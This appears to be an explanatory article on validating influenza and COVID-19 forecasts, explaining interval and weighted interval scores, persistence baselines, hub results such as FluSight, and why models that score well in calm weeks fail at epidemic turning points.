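# Validating epidemic forecasts across calm periods and turning points

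## What does it mean to validate an epidemic forecast?

An epidemic forecast estimates how many infections, hospital admissions or deaths health authorities will report in the weeks after the date it is issued. Public health agencies use forecasts, mainly of influenza, COVID-19 and other respiratory infections, to anticipate demand for hospital care and to inform the public. To validate the model behind a forecast, researchers use it to predict outcomes they already know, then check how close the predictions were and whether their stated uncertainty was about right.

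The result of a validation depends heavily on which dates are tested. An epidemic often has calm periods, when the level or the growth rate changes little, and a model can do well in them by extending the recent pattern. Around a turning point, where the series changes from rising to falling or the reverse, extending that pattern produces large errors. A model tested only in calm weeks can therefore score very well and still fail in the weeks when hospitals most need its forecasts.

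### One forecast, from origin to outcome

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has hosted influenza forecasting challenges every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The exercise, called FluSight, is a forecast hub, which collects dated forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and combines them. Hubs have become a standard way to organise such work, according to Schienle (2026) in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*. The time stamp on each submission matters as much as the common format because it shows that the team could not have known the outcome.

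Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, new hospital data come out each Wednesday, and teams have until 11 p.m. Eastern time that day to submit their forecasts. Wednesday 10 December 2025 was one forecast origin, the date on which a forecast is made and after which no later data may be used. The latest observation covered the week ending 6 December. Admissions had risen nearly 52% in a week, from 3,264 in the week ending 22 November to about 4,960 the following week, according to CDC figures reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *3 states with high virus levels*.

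The horizon is the time from the origin to the week being forecast. FluSight asks for forecasts of the week in progress and the three weeks after it. For each week, a team submits a set of quantiles, values below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. If the 97.5% quantile is 900, the team thinks there is a 97.5% chance of fewer than 900 admissions. Pairs of quantiles bound prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, for example, bound the 95% interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US COVID-19 hub used a fixed list of 23 quantiles. These give a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%.

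Hubs then combine forecasts from several models into an ensemble. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a hub whose main ensemble used the median of the member models' submitted values at each quantile. The median limits the effect of one badly wrong submission, perhaps caused by a software fault. FluSight also uses a median ensemble, which combined 38 forecasts from 30 groups on 10 December. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) reported that admissions would probably increase, with 5,400 to 26,800 likely in the week ending 27 December.

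If admissions had kept growing at the recent rate of 52% a week from the late-November figure, they would have reached about 26,400, just inside the upper limit of that range. They grew faster, and the first count for the week, published as preliminary in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, was 33,301. Nine months later, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) placed the national peak in that same week, at more than 40,000.

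The gap between 33,301 and 40,000 comes from late and corrected reports. On 10 December, CDC reported that fewer than 80% of hospitals nationwide had submitted complete data for the latest week. A data vintage is the version of a series available on a given date. Forecasters work from the vintage available on the forecast's origin date, while hubs usually score forecasts against a later, more complete one. CDC scored the 2023–24 forecasts against data published two days after the last forecasts were due. Forecasters must therefore also predict how much the recent data will be revised.

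### Scoring an interval

The December range missed, but "missed" is a crude verdict. A range of 0 to 300,000 would have caught the outcome and helped nobody. A useful score must charge for width as well as for error, and the interval score does both. For an interval with lower limit l and upper limit u, and an outcome y:

IS = (u − l), if y lies inside the interval

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below l

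IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above u

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigns to values outside the interval, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better. The factor 2/α increases the penalty for a miss when the forecaster was more confident, so each admission beyond the limit adds 40 points for a 95% interval and 4 for a 50% interval.

CDC's announcement did not give a probability for its range. If it was a 95% interval, the wider of the two that CDC draws in its season charts, its score on the preliminary count is 21,400 + 40 × 6,501 = 281,440, where 21,400 is the width of the range and 6,501 is how far the count exceeded the upper limit. With an outcome of 40,000 the score would be 549,400, so the same forecast can score about twice as badly on one data vintage as on another.

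A single interval says little about the rest of the distribution. The weighted interval score (WIS) therefore combines several intervals with the error of the median. Bracher and colleagues give it, for K intervals and a median m, as

WIS = 1/(K + ½) × [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ]

where the sum runs over the intervals k = 1 to K. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ inside the interval score. Each interval that misses thus adds the plain distance by which it missed, and each interval, hit or miss, adds a charge for its width. With no intervals at all, the WIS is simply the absolute error of the median. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for using wastewater data in disease forecasts, calls the score the de facto standard in the field.

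In a hypothetical example, a hospital forecasts 100 admissions for next week, with a 50% interval of 90 to 115 and a 90% interval of 70 to 150. It then admits 170 patients.

- The median is off by 70, and half of that is 35.
- The 50% interval is 25 wide and misses by 55. Its interval score is 25 + 4 × 55 = 245, and a quarter of that is 61.25.
- The 90% interval is 80 wide and misses by 20. Its interval score is 80 + 20 × 20 = 480, and one twentieth of that is 24.

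The total is 120.25. Dividing by 2.5, the number of intervals plus one half, gives a WIS of 48.1. The width of the intervals contributes 4.1 points, and the other 44 are a penalty for predicting too low. Hubs often report this split into dispersion, overprediction and underprediction, because it shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low.

Now compare a more cautious forecast with the same median, and add a quiet week in which 105 people arrive.

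| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS, outcome 105 | WIS, outcome 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90–115 | 70–150 | 5.1 | 48.1 |
| Wide | 80–130 | 50–200 | 9.0 | 38.0 |

The narrow forecast scores better in the quiet week and worse in the surge. Both results are appropriate, because a score should reward precision when precision is warranted. But the ranking of the two models will depend on how many of the test weeks resemble the surge.

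The WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. The older logarithmic score is also proper, but it depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the value that occurred. The two scores can rank forecasts differently when an outcome lies far outside expectations. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a sharper one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score ranks the forecast centred on 60 higher, because its broader spread leaves slightly more probability at 190. The WIS favours the one centred on 80, by 87.8 to 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to the outcome. Closeness seems the better criterion for a hospital planning beds, since the 95% quantile implied 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other. Bracher and colleagues concede that the harsher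 logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

### Coverage, the baseline and relative WIS

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within a model's intervals. If 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, the model is well calibrated at that level; if they contain it only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident. Researchers can compute coverage over a whole season or, as in *EpiFlow*, for a single date, as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the outcome. Single-date coverage is more informative around a turning point, because a season's average can be acceptable even when the intervals miss the outcome in nearly every location during the same two weeks. Coverage does not penalise wide intervals, so hubs report it alongside the WIS and do not rank models on it alone.

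A raw WIS is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A score of 500 may be excellent for Texas in January and poor for Alaska in May. Hubs therefore compare models with a persistence baseline, which carries the last observed value forward. In the German and Polish hub, the baseline predicted the latest weekly count for every future week and based the width of its intervals on the scatter of five recent observations. The organisers also ran a second simple reference, which continued the latest growth rate if the last three observations had all risen or all fallen. A model that beats persistence in a steadily growing epidemic may be doing no more than extrapolating recent growth, as the second reference does.

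A persistence forecast is harder to beat than it looks. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

Relative WIS compares a model's WIS with the baseline's, and a value below 1 means the model did better. If the wide forecast in the table were the baseline, the narrow forecast would have a relative WIS of 0.57 in the quiet week and 1.27 in the surge. Studies calculate relative WIS differently, so 0.8 in one is not equivalent to 0.8 in another. CDC takes logarithms of the counts before scoring, then divides a geometric mean of the model's scores by that of the baseline. *EpiFlow* ranks models by comparing every pair, and its baseline is ARIMA, a standard statistical time-series model, instead of persistence.

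Missing forecasts also complicate validation because a team could improve its average score by skipping difficult weeks. To prevent this, the German and Polish hub gave each missing forecast the worst score that any other model received for that week and target. CDC excludes from its evaluation any model that submitted fewer than 75% of the forecasts.

A model is validated only for a particular purpose. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) compared six configurations of one influenza model on the 2013–14 season in ten US regions. It scored eight features of the epidemic curve, such as the height and date of the peak, with six measures of error. No configuration was best on every feature, and different error measures ranked the configurations differently even for a single feature.

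### Training data, validation window and test period

Building a forecasting model also uses past data. Training data are the past observations from which a computer estimates the model's internal quantities, such as the usual shape of a flu season. The modeller must still decide how many past weeks to use, which extra data to include, and how wide to make the intervals. To do so, the modeller compares candidates on a validation window, a stretch of past dates used to tune a model or choose among models. The chosen model is then evaluated on a test period, a stretch of later dates that nobody used during tuning.

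Modelers keep these apart because of overfitting, which occurs when a model is adjusted so closely to its data that it reproduces accidents as well as lasting patterns. For example, last winter's curve may contain a dip because one group of hospitals reported late. A flexible model can learn that dip, fit last winter closely, and wrongly predict another dip this winter. Choosing among candidate models carries the same risk. If a team tries a hundred versions on ten weeks of data, the winner probably owes some of its lead to luck, and its score on those weeks will overstate its accuracy. Scores from the test period do not have this bias, provided that the team looks at them only once and does not tune the model again afterward.

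A test period guards against mistaking luck in the validation window for skill, but it can't expose weaknesses in conditions that neither period includes. If both periods are calm, a model that extends the current trend will pass both without luck, and its forecasts at turning points will remain untested.

A back-test runs a model as if from past dates, called origins, and compares its forecasts with what followed. Tabataba and colleagues describe the usual procedure. At week k, the researcher gives the model the observations y(1) to y(k), uses it to predict the next w weeks, and compares these predictions with what was later observed. The researcher then moves k forward by one and repeats the process. This rolling origin turns one season into many forecasts, although forecasts from neighbouring weeks share most of their data and tend to fail together.

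The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University publishes back-tests on the 2023–24 season alongside reports on the forecasts it made live in 2024–25. The live season is the natural test period, but it is seldom perfectly clean. Delphi's *season summary 2025* describes the model the group submitted as "a moving target" that changed a number of times. It also scores a recreation of that model with updated methods. The recreation is useful for evaluating the current design, but it counts as a back-test because its builders had already seen the season.

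### Why epidemics turn

Whether past dates are a fair guide depends on what was making the numbers rise or fall at the time. The central quantity is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects under current conditions. When R is 1.3, a thousand infections lead to 1,300 in the next round of transmission and 1,690 in the round after; when R is 0.8, they lead to 800 and then 640. New infections rise while R is above 1 and fall while it is below 1, so they reach a turning point when R crosses 1. Hospital admissions turn somewhat later because people become seriously ill days after infection.

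An epidemic can turn without a dramatic event. If R drops from 1.3 to 1.1, the epidemic grows more slowly, and a forecast that extends the earlier trend is somewhat too high. If R drops by the same amount again, to 0.9, the epidemic shrinks while the forecast still shows growth. Forecasting with a constant growth rate amounts to assuming that R will not change.

A regime change is a shift in what drives the reported numbers, and it can arise in three ways.

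An internal regime change comes from the epidemic itself, as infection leaves fewer people susceptible. In the simplest compartmental model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered, R equals its starting value multiplied by the fraction of people still susceptible. If R starts at 1.5, it reaches 1 when two thirds of the population remain susceptible, and infections then decline without any change in behaviour or policy. In *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) class such models as mechanistic, as distinct from statistical models, machine-learning models and hybrids of the two. A mechanistic model can predict a peak even when the data so far show only growth. The predicted date depends on how many people are susceptible, which is hard to know during an epidemic.

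External regime changes include new variants, lockdowns, school holidays and changes in behavior. In early 2021, policy in Germany and Poland was fairly stable, which made forecasting easier than it had been the previous autumn. Then the Alpha variant took over, and German cases, which had been falling, rebounded in March. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that this reversal was hard to predict. Only four of the 15 models represented more than one variant, and only in some weeks. Case counts alone gave little warning, because falling cases of the old variant can hide rising cases of the new one until the new one dominates.

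A change in how an epidemic is measured alters the reported numbers without any change in the epidemic itself. The United States paused mandatory hospital reporting of influenza in 2024, and CDC's charts omit the data from 27 April to 31 October of that year. A model trained on data from before and after such a change can wrongly attribute the resulting shift in the numbers to transmission.

External and measurement changes are hard to separate during holidays, which alter both who meets whom and who goes to the doctor. In the last week of December 2025, the share of visits for flu-like illness in a US network of outpatient clinics rose to 8.2%, and CDC cautioned that the rise might partly reflect fewer routine visits over the holidays. In Germany, Schienle found that Christmas effects pushed some models' nowcasts (estimates of current activity made before late reports arrive) too high in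 early January.

Several of these applied to the December forecast at once. Most of the influenza A(H3N2) viruses that CDC had characterised belonged to a single subclade, K, and antibodies raised against the vaccine's reference virus recognised only three of 59 tested A(H3N2) viruses well. The holidays had begun, and many hospitals' reports were incomplete. Admissions data alone cannot show how much each factor contributed to the surge, so even with hindsight a researcher may know that a test date contains a regime change without being sure which kind.

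## How badly do forecasts do when an epidemic changes direction?

In the 2025–26 influenza season, the FluSight ensemble was one of the better models overall but missed both the steepest rise and the fall that followed. CDC evaluated forecasts of weekly hospital admissions that teams submitted between 22 November 2025 and 20 May 2026 for the nation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, 39 of which submitted enough forecasts for CDC to score. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction. Google's model ranked first (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*).

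Yet the 95% intervals of the ensemble's national forecasts missed both the increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January. The 10 December forecast was among those that missed the increase. Missing the decrease is perhaps more surprising, because the missed decrease came two to three weeks after the national peak.

A model can place seventh despite missing two turns because a ranking only compares models with one another. If every model misses the same surge by a similar margin, none of them drops in the ranking. The baseline misses the surge too, so a forecast that would have left a hospital badly short of beds can still have a respectable relative WIS. The score also averages over about 26 weekly rounds, most of which were not close to a sharp change.

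While the season was under way, CDC warned in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) that ensemble forecasts "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends". It added that accuracy had already declined during rapid changes that winter.

A different type of model might not have solved the problem. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that performance varied by season and that no single type was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the years when teams forecast flu-like illness, but not consistently in the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions.

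### A German winter with a late peak

The German hub's results for 2024–25 show a different error at the peak. Eight models forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI). Health authorities revised both series after publication, so the forecasters combined their models with a nowcast of the most recent weeks.

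In the season Schienle describes, many models predicted too flat a curve and too early a turn. For SARI, they predicted that admissions would start falling in late January, but admissions peaked in mid-February. Schienle reports that the forecasts were still well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks. Most of the differences from the persistence baseline were statistically significant once the comparison included forecasts for separate age groups.

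A hospital that relied on those forecasts would have expected relief two or three weeks before it came. The models predicted the peak too early, so they were not simply extending recent growth, which would have shown it too late or not at all.

The German ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike ensembles in earlier related projects, it did not consistently beat its members. Combining models offers little protection against an error that most of them share. If six of eight models predict a downturn in January, their median will too. One winter in one country is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that forecasts can be well calibrated over a season and still predict the peak poorly.

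### COVID-19 cases, phase by phase

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a much larger record. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases one to four weeks ahead. Teams had submitted them to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. Those 73 weeks included the winter surge of 2020–21, the rise and fall of the Delta variant, and the start of the Omicron wave.

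There is less evidence here than the number of forecasts suggests. About 97% of the forecasts were for counties, and epidemics in counties of the same country tend to rise and fall together. The evidence on turning points therefore comes from a handful of national waves, each observed in many places.

To compare phases, the researchers estimated the reproduction number, R, for each week and jurisdiction and used it to label each forecast week as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves). They then fitted a regression for each team, with the logarithm of a normalised WIS as the outcome. The regression adjusted for horizon and for the number of reported cases, because WIS tends to be larger when counts are larger.

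Most models did better in peak and nadir weeks than when cases were increasing or decreasing. Skill was generally lowest in the increasing phase and second lowest in the decreasing phase. Only two forecasts, both ensembles, beat the baseline in all four phases. Skill was measured against the baseline's average score over all phases, so some of the pattern reflects how hard each phase is for any model, including the baseline.

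In a week labelled as a peak, R is near 1 and case counts change slowly, so a nearly flat forecast scores well. Good scores in those weeks therefore don't show that models are good at predicting peaks. The errors from failing to predict a peak probably fall in the increasing and decreasing weeks on either side of it.

Coverage was worst when the epidemic was growing. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories fell within the hub ensemble's 95% intervals, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage dropped below 50% again in the growth phases of the Delta and Omicron waves, so in all three waves the intervals missed at least ten times as often as they should have.

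The ensemble did not usually get the direction wrong. Lopez and colleagues found that in many of the periods when it performed badly, it predicted a possible or probable rise or fall but not how fast cases would change. A reader could therefore often rely on its forecast that cases would probably rise, even in weeks when the predicted numbers were far too low.

Reporting problems do not seem to explain the results. The findings barely changed when the researchers excluded weeks whose counts health authorities had later revised, or when they excluded outliers, such as a week with an implausible jump in reported cases.

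LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models, looks like an exception because it outperformed all the others on most measures. It was the only one whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But its team submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Its forecasts covered the winter surge, so its lead did not come only from calm weeks, but nobody knows how well it would have performed in the next two waves.

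### Why the hub cut its longer-range forecasts

The organisers evaluated the forecasts as the pandemic went on, so by the autumn of 2021 they had seen these failures for nearly a year. In September 2021 the US hub dropped its longer-range forecasts of cases and hospital admissions from its official ensemble because they were too unreliable during surges. Lopez and colleagues scored a version of the ensemble that kept the forecasts for all four weeks ahead, so their results run through December.

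The ensemble's national forecasts missed a substantial fall in cases in January 2021 and a substantial rise in December 2021. Both times, the outcome was within the 95% interval one week ahead but not at longer horizons.

CDC published its last set of case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. For most locations, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, even the shortest, and the ensemble's WIS was the highest (worst) of the entire period. CDC then stopped posting case forecasts because coverage had been low in one surge after another.

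The ensemble beat the baseline over the period as a whole, so its forecasts were arguably better than nothing for a reader who knows how far to trust the intervals. But someone who takes a 95% interval at face value may be worse off with it than with no interval, because it appears to rule out the outcome that then occurs.

### Missed upturns, overshot peaks and narrow intervals

A bad score near a turning point can reflect several different failures, which have different consequences for a hospital.

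A model that misses an upturn predicts too few patients, as happened with COVID-19 cases in December 2021 and influenza admissions in December 2025. The WIS penalizes this error as underprediction. The practical result is a shortage of beds and staff, with little time to correct it.

A model that overshoots a peak keeps predicting high numbers after the epidemic has begun to recede, and a hospital may postpone operations to make room for patients who never come. The US ensembles overpredicted in this way when they missed the declines of January 2021 and January 2026. The German models made the opposite error in 2025, when they forecast a decline that had not yet started. Saying only that a model "got the peak wrong" is therefore too vague to help a planner.

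Intervals can also be too narrow, which is a separate fault from a misplaced median. Over the whole COVID-19 study, no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23%. These averages include calm weeks, but overconfidence was greatest during rapid rises and falls.

The persistence baseline's median assumes that cases will stay level, so it is wrong whenever they are growing or shrinking. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline still outperformed many teams in those phases, and they attribute this entirely to its wide intervals. Many teams could therefore have improved their scores by widening their own intervals, without knowing more about the epidemic.

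Wider intervals are only a partial remedy because, as Lopez and colleagues note, forecasts would be most useful if they were both reliable and precise. A model that only widens its intervals near a turning point reduces the third failure but does not fix the other two.

### Which horizons and targets suffer most

Forecast errors at a turning point grow quickly with the horizon. For example, weekly admissions at a hypothetical hospital are steady at 100, then grow by 50% a week for four weeks. They peak at 506 and then fall by a quarter each week. The table compares these admissions with two simple forecasts, one that repeats the latest value and one that extends the latest growth rate.

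| Weeks ahead | Upturn: outcome | Upturn: flat forecast | After the peak: outcome | After the peak: flat forecast | After the peak: growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 380 | 506 | 759 |
| 2 | 225 | 100 | 285 | 506 | 1,139 |
| 3 | 338 | 100 | 214 | 506 | 1,709 |
| 4 | 506 | 100 | 160 | 506 | 2,563 |

At the upturn, the flat forecast is 50 admissions too low after one week and 406 too low after four. At the peak, the growth forecast is about 380 too high after one week and 2,403 too high after four, while the flat forecast is off by only 346 after four weeks. A persistence baseline can therefore look very good just after a peak, simply because it does not extrapolate.

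The scoring scale affects how serious each error looks. In raw counts, the growth forecast's overshoot at four weeks is about six times as large as the flat forecast's undershoot at the upturn. The growth forecast is too high by a factor of 16, and the flat forecast is too low by a factor of five. On the logarithmic scale that CDC uses for influenza, the overshoot is therefore only about 1.7 times as large as the undershoot. A team that tunes its model on raw counts has a stronger incentive to avoid overshooting peaks than a team that tunes on logarithms.

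Reported cases have been the hardest target to forecast. Few established surveillance series change before cases do, so forecasters get little warning of a change. Deaths lag cases, so recent case counts help to predict them. Lopez and colleagues note that US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were generally more reliable than forecasts of cases, and that forecasts of hospital admissions in France also did well. The models in both countries generally used local case reports as an input.

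Cases are a more useful target than deaths for early action because they change sooner, but this also makes them harder to forecast. Much of the accuracy of a well-scored forecast of deaths may come from infections that have already happened, so a good score does not show that the same team could predict the next change in transmission.

Forecasts also tended to be worse for small places. In the COVID-19 data, most teams did better relative to the baseline for the nation than for states, and better for large counties than for small ones. A growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline for states and the nation but did worse than the baseline in smaller counties. Chance is a likely reason, since a single nursing home outbreak can double a small county's weekly count but barely change the national total. However, some other forecasting systems have performed better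 at smaller scales.

Forecasts still beat the baseline in many settings. For COVID-19 cases, 11 of 22 teams beat it nationally and seven did so for states and territories. For influenza admissions, 12 models beat it in 2022–23, twice as many as the season before, according to the *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. The ensemble from Europe's respiratory hub, which covers 26 countries, also beat the baseline over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, although its intervals were somewhat too narrow, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025).

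These gains in average accuracy are real, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy at turning points, because a model can outperform persistence on average by forecasting better during steady growth or decline.

### CDC's claim to identify peaks earlier

In October 2026, CDC announced that it had launched a website that identifies outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at the state level and up to a week and a half earlier in communities, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). This sounds like progress on forecasting when an epidemic will change direction.

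Identifying a peak is different from predicting one. Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, links the claim to CDC's page of reproduction-number estimates, *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*. The page gives the probability that infections are growing now. CDC labels a place "growing" if the probability is above 90%, "declining" if it is below 10%, and uses three categories in between. The page does not forecast the date or height of a peak.

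In Missouri that month, the estimated probability that influenza was growing exceeded 99%, yet hospitals had admitted only 34 people with influenza in the first week of October. Even if correct, the estimate doesn't indicate whether a severe season is coming.

CDC's *Behind the Model* describes a model that estimates R from daily emergency department visits. The model corrects the latest counts for late reports, projects visits two weeks ahead, and shifts the series back in time by the average delay between infection and a visit. This gives an approximate curve of infections, from which the model calculates R. The estimate of R can therefore fall below 1 while visits are still rising.

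For influenza, that shift provides a head start of only about five days, because CDC assumes an average of 1.55 days from infection to symptoms and 3.52 days from symptoms to an emergency visit. The rest of a two-to-three-week gain would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the two-week projection or from a comparison with slower methods that require several weeks of decline to identify a peak. CDC does not specify in its description which earlier approaches the claim refers to.

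It also gives no dates for any CDC test of the claim about peaks. The one dated test of the new model covers the 2024–25 respiratory season, when its one-week-ahead predictions matched or exceeded those of the method it replaced. That is evidence about short-range accuracy, but it does not measure how early the model detects a peak. In 2024, CDC also worked with New Mexico's health department to check CDC's trend categories against COVID-19 data. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes a national wave that summer in which the categories showed growth in May and a decline beginning in September. Those estimates came from the older method and were for COVID-19, not influenza.

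A test of the claim would need to count false alarms as well as weeks of warning gained, because a tool that predicted a peak every week would always be early. The German models of 2025 erred by placing the peak two or three weeks too early. The choice of seasons would also matter, because tests on ordinary influenza seasons would leave out the dates when a central assumption of CDC's model is most likely to fail. The model assumes that a stable fraction of infected people go to an emergency department. The agency warns that its estimates may be inaccurate for a time if that fraction shifts, for instance because a new variant causes more severe illness.

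## Why does a model that looks good in calm weeks fail at a turning point?

While an epidemic is growing, researchers can estimate its growth rate from case counts, but they can't tell much about when it will peak or how high. Several models can therefore fit the same weeks equally well and disagree about what comes next. If researchers choose among those models by their scores on past dates, and none of those dates is near a turning point, a model that would fail at one can still score well.

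### What a rising curve reveals

The simple compartmental model described earlier is known as the SIR model, for susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Early in an epidemic s is close to 1, so the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. Infections peak when s has fallen to γ/β, which makes di/dt zero. So early growth depends on the difference between β and γ, while the peak depends on their ratio. As *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) points out, the difference does not determine the ratio.

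Suppose one epidemic has a transmission rate of β = 0.21 and a recovery rate of γ = 0.07 per day, and another has β = 0.28 and γ = 0.14. Both initially grow at 0.14 per day and double about every five days. The first starts with a reproduction number of 3, and its peak has 30% of the population infected at once. The second starts with a reproduction number of 2 and peaks at 15%. If each begins with one infected person among ten million, the peaks come about a week apart.

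The date of the peak is much less certain when nobody knows what share of infections the authorities report. If they report one in ten, the true epidemic is ten times as large as it appears and will peak about 16 days sooner than if they report every infection, because that is how long infections take to grow tenfold at this rate. The reported curve rises at the same speed in either case.

With perfect data, a researcher could recover both parameters because the curve bends very slightly as susceptible people become scarcer, but in practice noise hides the bend. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated the first of these two epidemics, then made 1,000 noisy copies of the daily counts and fitted the model to each. The estimates fell along a line on which β − γ barely changed. The estimated reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to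 5.01 around a true value of 3, even though the data continued until more than half the population had caught the disease.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) measured how quickly simulated data identify different features of an SIR outbreak. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as it had been before any data arrived. The data identified the peak's height and timing more slowly, mostly as growth began to level off, though both were fairly well identified by the time the outbreak peaked. By then, a hospital has little time left to use the information. These results are still less pessimistic than those for β and γ, but they come from a simulation with little noise and unchanging conditions.

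*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports a similar result in real data from the Zika outbreaks in Brazil. Estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. They improved sooner when the researchers added information from outside the case counts, assuming a date for the turning point based on when mosquitoes become scarce each year.

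In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam (2026) fitted versions of the SIR model to the first 60 days of a simulated epidemic that peaked on day 95. The versions differed in one parameter, the fractional order, which researchers often interpret as a measure of how strongly an epidemic's past affects its present. Three versions fitted almost equally well, with growth rates between 0.119 and 0.124 per day, so a back-test confined to those 60 days would have given almost no basis for choosing among them. Yet they predicted peaks of about 21,800, 25,500 and 38,100 cases a day, while the true peak was about 29,100. Nothing about the simulated disease changed between day 60 and day 95.

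With the cleanest data, the researchers could tell the versions apart only a few days before the peak. With noisier counts, which are more typical of real surveillance, they often could not do so until well after the peak.

### Spain in March 2020

A lockdown makes the problem harder, because a slowing epidemic may or may not be about to turn. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, added confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so in the long run a share p/(p + q) of them remains exposed. Infections eventually fall only if

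β × p/(p + q) < rate at which infected people recover or die

If the lockdown is too weak to meet this condition, growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower rate. In both cases the curve bends, so the bend alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

The model was fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities closed. It fit the past data well, but its 95% interval ranged from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26% probability that the measures would produce a peak.

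The preprint *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) lists typical parameter values from that fit, including 0.7% of confined people leaving confinement each day. With those values, daily growth falls from about 50% before the lockdown to about 2%, and infections continue to rise until susceptible people begin to run out. If only 0.3% leave each day, the epidemic peaks after nearly three months. Yet on day 18 the two versions differ by only about 6% in the number of people infected, and infections are growing at about 14% and 13% a day. Ordinary reporting errors could easily hide differences this small.

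The uncertainty would have remained even with better data. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data generated from the model itself, and the range of possible outcomes was still wide. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. That does not show that 26% was too low, because the forecast assumed that conditions would stay the same, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The result applies to precise peak dates predicted while cases are still growing. Castro and colleagues accept that forecasts over short horizons can be useful.

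### Choosing a model by its score

When a growing curve fits many models, a researcher needs some other way to choose, and usually picks the one with the best score on past dates. For any model, the expected score on a randomly chosen date is

expected score = (1 − p) × calm score + p × turning score

where p is now the share of dates on which the epidemic turns. (It has nothing to do with the p in the lockdown model.) The researcher wants the model with the lowest expected score on future dates, but can only calculate the average over the validation window, where the share of turns may be different.

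Suppose two 95% intervals are both centred on 1,000 weekly admissions. The narrow one runs from 950 to 1,050 and the wide one from 700 to 1,300. In a calm week, 1,020 patients arrive. Both intervals contain this outcome, so each interval's score equals its width, 100 for the narrow one and 600 for the wide one. At a turning point, 1,300 patients arrive. The wide interval just contains this outcome and scores 600 again. The narrow interval misses by 250 admissions, and the penalty is 40 points per admission, so its score is 100 + 40 × 250 = 10,100.

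| Share of dates that are turns | Narrow interval, expected score | Wide interval, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 600 |
| 1 in 50 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 20 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,100 | 600 |

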